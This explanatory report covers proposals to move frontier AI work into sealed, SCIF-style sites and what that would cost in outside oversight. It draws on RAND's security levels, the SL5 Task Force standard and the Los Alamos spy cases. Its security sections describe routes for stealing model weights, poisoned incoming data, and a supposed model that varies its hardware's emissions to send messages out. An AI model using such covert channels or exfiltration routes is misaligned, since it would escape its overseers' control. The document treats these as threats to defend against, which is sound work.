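# Physical Isolation of Frontier AI Work and External Accountability

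## Isolation, secrecy and accountability in AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that their developers have not released. A handful of private companies build them, mostly in ordinary offices and large commercial data centres. Since 2024 a number of American writers and officials have argued that this work should move to a guarded site with vetted staff and no connection to outside networks, modelled on the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. They want to prevent rival states, above all China, from stealing the results. But such a site would also keep out inspectors, reporters and most members of Congress, and outsiders would lose much of their ability to find out what happens inside and to object.

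### What a thief would take

A finished AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying for the research behind it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that copying the file is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, even though it may be terabytes in size. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards.

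Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. A researcher can carry them out of the building in memory, without copying a file. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a section of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that these secrets deserved protection sooner than model weights did. He estimated that they would be worth as much to China as having ten times its computing power or more. If better methods raise efficiency roughly threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), a two-year lead in methods is worth as much as a tenfold larger cluster. The estimate holds only if the rival would not have found the methods independently, and Chinese laboratories have since found many of them.

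States have military and economic reasons to want both. Theft is also cheap compared with training a model. Training runs were approaching $1 billion each in 2025, on chips that US export controls aim to keep from China. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model able to do AI research itself, because the thief could then use it to build the next one.

The extent of past theft is harder to establish. In one documented case, an intruder with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. In another, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, went much further and called every American frontier laboratory "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. That judgement rests largely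 on interviews with unnamed insiders and security professionals. It may well be right, but outside readers cannot check it.

The most attractive target is often a model that the public has never seen. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them, a practice usually called internal deployment. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind the major chatbots each spend months in this state. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to hold that model back for months. Companies delay release partly for safety testing, which is good, and partly for competition, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot use it. Frontier AI work is therefore already quite secretive, even without physical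 isolation.

### Isolation and secrecy

Isolation limits who may enter the place where work is done, while secrecy limits who may know what happens there. An isolated site has a perimeter, guards, a list of admitted people and usually an air gap, which means its computers have no network connection to the outside world. A site can be isolated without being secret. A nuclear power station has a fence and armed guards, yet anyone can look up its owner, purpose and accident record. An AI company can also be secretive without being isolated, with staff who go home across San Francisco every evening while nobody outside the company knows what last month's training run produced.

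In practice, though, isolation tends to bring secrecy. A ban on phones in the building stops both spies and whistleblowers from taking photographs with them. Fewer people see the work, so fewer can talk about it, and compartmentation (giving each worker only the information needed for their own task) means most of them know only part of it. Remote locations add to the secrecy. Harris and Harris want new data centres far from cities, partly because spies would find them harder to approach, and partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal details that matter for security. But neighbours, local councils and reporters first learn about data centres through those same records.

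This secrecy would not extend to the existence of the site. Los Alamos appeared on no map, but a cluster for training the largest models draws so much power that the United States could not hide it from China. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed on this, from intelligence officers to Department of Energy officials. A rival government would therefore know that the site existed and roughly how large it was. Physical isolation can still hide how capable the models are, what has gone wrong with them, and who decided to continue.

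### External accountability

External accountability is the ability of people outside a project to learn what it does, question it and impose consequences. Each of these is of little use without the others. For example, a committee that can cut a project's budget can't respond to a bad test result it never hears about.

Different groups hold different parts of this ability. Legislatures can summon witnesses and approve funding. Courts can compel documents and award damages, and regulators can inspect, fine or forbid. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, mostly gather information and ask questions, and they seldom have the power to stop a release. Staff who speak out can reveal things that no outsider would have thought to ask about. The press publicizes what it finds, and voters can remove the officials responsible.

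These groups depend on one another. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". His outlet, The Intercept, obtained this detail by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and any legislator can now take the matter up. The Act exempts properly classified information, so the same request about a classified contract would probably have failed.

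AI labs are not fully open to outside scrutiny now, so a sealed site is best compared with current practice. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and dozens of people on both sides complained to them that company policy teams filtered what officials heard. Harris and Harris also suggest that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing body, examined models before release only when companies volunteered them.

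Supporters of a national project would add that it improves accountability. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to leave such power with chief executives when courts, laws and a military chain of command have long checked the power of the state. Gibbons (2026), who criticizes nuclear comparisons in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also worries about company heads making consequential decisions alone. The argument is serious, but it is about who commands the project, and an elected president could command a site that the public and most of Congress know almost nothing about. Whether government control improves accountability depends a great deal on the cleared overseers, meaning the legislators, judges, inspectors or evaluators whom the government allows to see secret work in order to check it.

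### From an open office to a sealed site

People who argue about "locking down the labs" often have different ways of protecting frontier AI in mind. Most of these fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What sits behind the barrier | What keeps staff quiet | How outsiders find things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Little beyond normal corporate security | Confidentiality agreements | Released models, lawsuits, company reports, leaks |
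| Company with locked-down systems | The weights and the few people who handle them | Confidentiality agreements | As above, though fewer employees know the model at first hand |
| Classified enclave | Particular rooms, networks and uses | Security clearances and criminal law | Cleared overseers; outlines of contracts and budgets |
| Sealed national project | Researchers, training, data centres and use | Clearances, criminal law, restrictions on leaving | Cleared overseers, if the law provides for any |

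A classified enclave is made up of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings constructed to US government rules for handling highly classified material. A SCIF typically has thick walls and armed guards. Its computers have no outside connection, and visitors leave even their fitness trackers at the door.

There is disagreement about how much physical isolation security requires. Sella Nevo is the lead author of the RAND study that defined five levels of AI security, the highest of which (SL5) is meant to withstand the most capable states. He told AI Frontiers that even SL5 would not put a whole organisation in a SCIF, because most laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights. On that view, a company could lock down a small group and stay an ordinary workplace for everyone else. Aschenbrenner wanted all research personnel in a SCIF.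 The difference makes sense because Nevo was talking about protecting weights, which sit on particular machines, while Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect algorithmic secrets, which researchers carry with them wherever they go.

Accountability changes most when a company's secrets become state secrets, because an employee who discloses classified material risks prison, not just the job loss and lawsuit that can follow from breaking a confidentiality agreement. Aschenbrenner counted the power to threaten imprisonment among the things that only a government could bring to AI security. He had spies and careless talkers in mind, but a worried engineer would face the same threat.

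Real cases do not always fit one row of the table. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, otherwise belongs near the top, but some of the reported controls on its staff and investors come from the bottom. It reportedly made certain employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets, and would-be investors reportedly had to go through provincial party officials first.

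### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

The idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gave it a wide audience. OpenAI had fired him shortly before, allegedly for leaking sensitive information; he had also written an internal memo criticising the company's security. In the essay's chapter *The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across all cognitive tasks). A few hundred core researchers would "move to a secure location". He thought outright nationalisation was less likely than a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the state, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He offered this mainly as a forecast and believed the project would come whether or not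 anyone liked it.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), issued in November 2024, was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the top defence priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders first. These measures were meant to provide money and speed, and none involved guards or a closed town. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken described the programme as a matter of "contract vehicles with AI companies" and said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think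 tank SCSP, also proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. By February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gladstone's April 2025 report, published with many passages blacked out, again proposed a sealed site. Harris and Harris based the report on a year's work and more than 100 interviews. They proposed new data centres on remote land, with cleared contractors or an equivalent, because teams studying the question had preliminarily concluded that existing buildings could not reach the necessary standard. The Department of Energy would probably own the project. However, most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it day to day. The government could hardly pay for it alone either, since the big cloud companies' spending for 2025 already came to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary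 budget. Harris and Harris therefore also settled on a public-private partnership, with checks on its leaders and protection for whistleblowers.

The later *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is about safeguards within such a project, including a board with the legal power to block the training of new models. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for a public takeover because he distrusts the oligarchs who own the technology, and his argument does not depend on the threat of Chinese espionage.

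None of this shows that a sealed project is inevitable. Many technologies, including electricity and computing, matter enormously to armies, yet governments have mostly bought them from an open industry and kept only the final military application secret.

### The position in December 2026

So far, events look more like that second pattern. Companies still carry out frontier development in the United States, and the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google as firms aiming at AGI or superintelligence. Outsiders know little about how well these firms guard their models. The clearest public indication is an old one from 2025, when Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second of RAND's five levels, far below what is needed to stop a determined state attack.

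Classified use, by contrast, has grown quickly. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. Anthropic was not included (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), although its models were already in use on those networks. The company had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two went to court.

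A senior Pentagon official told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military data system, had switched to models from OpenAI and xAI. The public could follow this dispute because one party was a private company, free to refuse the terms and to sue. A sealed national project would include fewer companies with that freedom. Some of the government's dealings with the industry are already hidden. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were preparing secret safety measures together, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

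In all these deals the military runs models that companies developed for the commercial market. A project announced on 30 July 2026 may go further. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to the largest AI laboratories, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a cloud for US intelligence and defence agencies inside SCIF-accredited data centres (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). CoreWeave's announcement is worded as a plan, so the service may not be running yet. It covers training as well as inference (the everyday running of a finished model). The training might only adapt existing models to secret data, but it could also produce new ones, in which case some AI development would take place in rooms that only cleared people can enter.

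## How an isolated facility stops theft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list what an AI company would have to build, buy and forbid so that a rival state could not steal its best models. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff at leading AI companies and former government officials. The standard has no legal force. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on full protection within six months of deciding to.

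The Task Force has in mind a company whose models can nearly do AI research on their own. Such a company would gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could better afford the revenue lost by cutting customers off from the model.

### RAND's five security levels

The Task Force took its target from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop one of five classes of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

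| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard |
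| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

SL3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a company has excellent software security but forgets a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief will take that copy.

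RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one and that anyone who tried would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. Public evidence can't settle this because states hide their best operations, so the upper levels are best read as informed guesses about what would be enough.

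### Where companies stand

Companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few had perhaps begun some SL4 work, and some were much further behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own laptops. This was her informal impression, and it is now eighteen months old.

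Written commitments are a little firmer. Under its policy, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aims to be highly protected against criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which is close to SL3. This aim does not cover a state that targets Anthropic specifically and develops new methods to do so. The company expects to need a higher standard later.

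According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model that leaked. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

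Nobody has claimed to have reached SL5. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined top state. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed protecting weights from such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. The Institute for Security and Technology, the Task Force's parent organisation, predicts on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on current trends AI will automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5. If so, the models most worth stealing will exist for a while without the protection that experts think they need.

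### From the outer network to the weights

The outermost electronic layer is an air gap around the network where developers train and run the protected models, so a hacker abroad has nothing to connect to. The network can still include several buildings, even an office in San Francisco, provided that encrypted lines join them and every room with a terminal meets the same construction rules. A company could therefore meet the Task Force's standard without moving its researchers to a remote site, which puts the Task Force closer to Nevo's position than to Aschenbrenner's.

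Researchers in an isolated facility still need new data and software from outside, and an attacker can plant corrupted training examples or hidden instructions in either. Incoming data must wait in a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen it and people review whatever the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, but they still require it, along with research into better methods.

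The research network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller zones for the machines that handle the model's weights directly to train it, run it, adjust it and examine its internal workings. The enclaves are meant to stop an attacker who has already entered the network, perhaps with a stolen password. A researcher outside an enclave can send the model a question and get an answer but can't open the file of weights.

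Enclave machines run only programs that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed, which keeps out malicious software. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, as they normally would, so they try out new code in the wider network. An attacker may still be able to combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, even though each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to check the sequence too, or the organisation to approve only larger blocks of code that cannot leak data when combined.

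Much of the protection depends on the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation. Each sits in an ordinary host computer, and an attacker who controls the host might read the chip's memory. The standard calls for accelerators that deny the host access, decrypt data only internally and encrypt everything they send to one another. They must also be able to prove which software they are running. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host's processor for their protection, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks.

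A spy could also alter a chip before it reaches the site, and a backdoor in the hardware would bypass every other measure. Buyers must vet their suppliers, inspect components for tampering and counterfeits, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They must also start early, because manufacturers can't add most of these security features after finishing the design.

### Walls and cables

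The standard takes its construction requirements from the US government's rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, ideally without windows, and sound insulation prevents people outside from overhearing conversations. Visitors and staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind someone with a badge. Motion sensors cover the interior. If secret material is not locked away, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

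Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals and disturbs the power supply, and a well-equipped spy can reconstruct data from these traces. Shielding around the room and filtering on the power lines are meant to prevent this. Racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also want the racks shielded against a less familiar risk, that an advanced model might learn to vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

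The standard also bans phones, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment, so that a spy cannot turn an employee's device into a bug.

Cables between sites can be wiretapped. At each end, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the data. Cables carrying traffic from the enclaves must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit wherever they leave the secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by one of the most capable states.

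### How long the weights would take to leave

If all of this fails and an attacker gains control of a machine inside an enclave, the last electronic defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave per second. Because the limit is in the hardware, it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

The time needed to transfer a file equals its size in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. For example, a model with 2 terabytes of weights has 16 trillion bits to transfer, while a 200-kilobyte technical note has 1.6 million. These sizes and the rates below are illustrative, because the standard gives no figures and each organisation would set its own limit.

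| Rate | 2 terabytes of weights | 200-kilobyte note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast link with no cap) | About 27 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second (a cap) | About 185 days | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second (1 per cent of the cap) | About 51 years | Under 3 minutes |

The last row matters because a careful thief would use only part of the connection, since legitimate traffic needs most of it and a sudden change would attract attention. With a cap in place, the thief has to stay hidden for months or decades, during which the company may well discover the intrusion or replace the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a complementary method that checks a model's outputs for smuggled weights. This method also aims to slow covert theft, from minutes or hours to days or years, and would move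 a company from SL3 towards SL4.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that people legitimately need to take out, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model, the theft would take 46 days instead of 185. A thief with access to four enclaves holding the same model could also finish in 46 days by taking a different quarter of the weights from each. A company whose model does a lot of useful work will also want to let more data out.

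RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The Task Force suggests saving bandwidth by summarising results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. With the second option, anyone checking the model from outside the enclave would see its answers but not its written reasoning, a drawback the Task Force does not discuss.

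The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out in a bag. The standard requires people to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, so guards and searches remain necessary.

### Why ideas need a different defence

As the last column of the table shows, no setting of the cap stops a short document from leaving while letting research continue. A cap that delays the weights for half a year delays the note by less than two seconds. To hold the note back for 185 days, the company would have to cut the rate to a tenth of a bit per second. A single page of plain text would then take nearly three days to leave, and nobody could work.

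Stealing an algorithmic secret may not even require a document. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier scale to unpublished methods, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Participants said that someone could give away a major advance in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, would have been compact enough to leak this way. The experts worried most about this kind of human contact. They judged that even amateurs could exploit some routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords.

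Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a large state with its own AI industry might prefer the method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentation as the main defence. At the upper levels they add shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures are much more intrusive than locking up the machines that hold the weights, because they control whom researchers meet, what they say and where they go. A company could choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods. Thiergart and colleagues likewise base the building requirements on whether the organisation wants to protect its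 algorithmic secrets as well as its weights and encryption keys.

A site that protects only its model weights can in principle leave staff free to talk, but one that also protects ideas has to restrict the channels through which outsiders would learn that something was wrong. Inspectors, legislators and reporters need to hear about results, methods and decisions, and rarely need a copy of the weights. Staff can convey this information in conversation, just as they can convey an algorithmic secret.

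### Vetting and two-person rules

The standard divides staff into five sensitivity tiers, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, investigators also interview candidates and their referees. This vetting is meant to catch planted applicants and people a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

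Staff with more access have more obligations. Those in the third tier must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company monitors everyone to some extent, and custodians intensively.

Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian. Two people must also be present in the secure rooms at all times. These rules stop a lone insider from copying or altering a model, but not two insiders working together. They also can't stop trusted employees from remembering what they learn, which is partly why closed sites such as Los Alamos have had spies.

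Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure rooms without a continuous escort, and every terminal on the isolated network has to be in such a room. Read literally, these rules would require every researcher who uses the network either to pass the strictest vetting or to work under continuous escort. This seems inconsistent with the description of the top tier as a small group of custodians, and a later version will presumably have to resolve it.

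### What the protection costs

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and suggests the government own them, with private partners running them as contractors run the national laboratories. He would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Construction and chip design take years, so a company that waits for a dangerous model before it starts will be too late.

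The loss of research speed is harder to quantify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at their third level and to reshape how an organisation works at the fourth and fifth. In 2025, Thiergart said that the compartmentation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively, and that government clearances took too long. Many of the best engineers are not US citizens, and hardly any want to live beside a remote data centre. The standard reflects these worries by allowing city offices and relying on private vetting.

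Training across several sites is a more concrete problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that developers link data centres because a single site runs short of power, cooling and space. Microsoft, for example, joins its sites with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. The sites have to exchange updates constantly, and a full update for a large model can be about as big as its weights. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange of 2 terabytes would take half a year.

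The standard forbids direct network links between enclaves, so data must be carried between them on disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might synchronise this way once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative. If it does not work, the developer must fit the whole training run into one facility. The rule against linked enclaves would then favour a few very large sites, even though the standard allows the wider network to spread over many.

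Competition makes all of these burdens harder to bear. As Nevo points out, a company that slows down for security falls behind American rivals that do not, while the rest of the country would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

### Who checks that the protection works

Outsiders do not yet have an official standard for checking such a site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most common security standards with the needs of a data centre for frontier training. It found the standards sound for the environments they covered, but none had been designed for frontier training. For example, they do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case of a breakdown. A stolen checkpoint gives the thief a portable copy of the model. Standard monitoring tools may also be unable to handle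 the volume of traffic inside a training cluster.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, has started to fill the gap with draft SP 800-239, an analysis by Guo and Tomlinson published in July 2026 and open for comment until September. The draft covers threats such as corrupted firmware, theft by insiders, including autonomous AI agents, and attacks on the links between sites. It also mentions rate limits for high-security sites. But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the staff and the full supply chain to a separate effort. Its recommendations are basic and voluntary, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that the field still lacks established standards and best practices.

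Under the SL5 Standard, the company certifies itself, with its chief security officer or site manager taking the place of the government official who would accredit a SCIF. The company also decides which of its models need protection and how tight the bandwidth cap should be. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the officer who signs the certificate works for the people who want the model finished.

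They are equally unsure whether private vetting would be strong enough. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The possible remedies are classified contracts, information from government agencies or new legislation. Any of these would increase the state's involvement in the company, and classified contracts would bring criminal penalties for disclosure. A private version of SL5 could therefore become a government one if its vetting proved too weak.

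Version 0.1 does not provide for outside evaluators to test the models for dangerous behaviour. It describes how to escort a vendor through the secure rooms, but not how an independent tester would get a terminal, a clearance or permission to publish. It also does not protect staff who report a danger to someone outside. The NIST guidance on insider threats that it reproduces treats disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs. These can precede espionage, but they also describe an engineer who keeps objecting to an unsafe decision.

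Companies must plan for an evaluator's access years ahead because it affects the layout of the rooms, the vetting tiers and the amount of data that may leave an enclave, all of which are difficult to change after construction. Such access therefore fits the scope of the first version of the Task Force's standard, which covers only what companies must prepare that early, although the Task Force could fairly answer that it set out to write a security standard.

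## Spies at Los Alamos and the limits of a closed site

Nobody has yet built an SL5 facility, so the evidence on how well closed sites resist a determined state comes from older ones. Advocates of a sealed AI project most often cite Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. At least four people who worked there during the war spied for the Soviet Union, and the site's security officers caught none of them.

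### Life behind the fence

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the Manhattan Project's leaders wanted a new laboratory in the New Mexico mountains because they thought universities, where most research on nuclear fission had taken place, were too porous. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, first planned to put the scientists in uniform. He gave way after objections from many of the physicists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was trying to recruit.

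The scientists remained civilians, but they lived on an Army post. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a wire fence nine and a half feet high around the technical buildings, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community. Military police guarded the gates, and everyone needed a clearance and a pass. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. After that they could take trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Army intelligence officers watched the surrounding towns.

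From December 1943, censors read all private mail. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, residents left outgoing letters unsealed, but Oppenheimer insisted that censors cut nothing from incoming ones. Security staff also reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls.

Groves added strict compartmentation, and nobody could travel between the project's sites without his permission. Oppenheimer thought physicists had to talk to one another to solve the hardest problems, and he won a partial exemption inside Los Alamos. Under his rules of June 1943, a document could go to anyone who would work better, or keep secrets more easily, after reading it. He left conversation unregulated. Scientists also met every week for a technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the wider project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

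People at Los Alamos often broke the security rules, and night patrols picked up about thirty unlocked documents a week. Across the Manhattan Project, security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the official history summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

### Four spies

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | How he got in | How investigators found him |
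|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist on the plutonium bomb | British clearance, which the Americans accepted | Decrypted Soviet cables; arrested in February 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the same bomb | Recruited as a young Harvard graduate | Decrypted cables; never charged, and publicly named only in 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist | Army posting | Fuchs's courier led the FBI to him in June 1950 |
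| Oscar Seborer | Electrical technician on firing circuits | Army posting | An FBI informant, in 1954–55; publicly named only in 2019 |

Fuchs had been an active communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history, recounts that he received clearance to work on Britain's own atomic project from 1941. Groves later accepted an assurance that British security had cleared every member of the visiting British team. British officials chose not to tell the Americans much about Fuchs's past. One MI5 officer thought Fuchs would be less of a security risk in America, because he would find it hard to meet communists there.

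Seborer came from a family of committed communists, but the Army wanted his engineering training. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) found that he ran into trouble with security agencies only after the war. In 1949 the commander of a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. He left the country in 1951, before the FBI had any sign that he was a spy, and lived in Moscow until his death in 2015.

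The shortage of talent also made strict vetting harder. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main physicists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the research, overruled the Navy. He argued that a risky scientist who already understood the subject would spread less information inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

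Most of the spies acted from conviction. Hall was 19 when he volunteered to a Soviet representative in New York. Fuchs met his courier, Harry Gold, at a bridge in Santa Fe and gave him sketches of the plutonium bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*. The guards and censors could do little about a trusted scientist who went into town and talked to someone.

Investigators identified Fuchs only because Soviet intelligence had made a mistake. Soviet officers in the United States reported to Moscow by encrypted cable, in a code that should have been unbreakable, but they used it incorrectly. From 1946, American codebreakers in a programme named Venona were able to read some of the wartime messages. The cables also exposed Hall, but prosecutors had too little other evidence against him and would not reveal Venona in open court. According to the Department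 of Energy's *The VENONA Intercepts*, Moscow had known about the programme since 1949 through Kim Philby, its agent in British intelligence. The American public did not learn of it officially until 1995.

As far as historians know, the project's security kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. It also kept the bomb secret from the American public and nearly all of Congress. Groves told a hearing after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. This is a worrying precedent for a sealed AI project, because the security methods were effective at preventing domestic scrutiny even though they failed to stop Soviet intelligence.

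### What the Soviet programme gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It used the American implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Carr and McGehee (2021) point out in *The fourth atomic spy* that Fuchs had helped to develop implosion and knew as much about it as anyone, and they consider his information almost certainly the most useful. Hall's reports gave Soviet scientists a second account to check against Fuchs's, which mattered because their superiors feared a trap. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected disinformation.

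Fuchs also warned of a problem that Soviet physicists had not discovered, because they had no plutonium to test. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can set off the chain reaction too early and ruin a simpler type of bomb.

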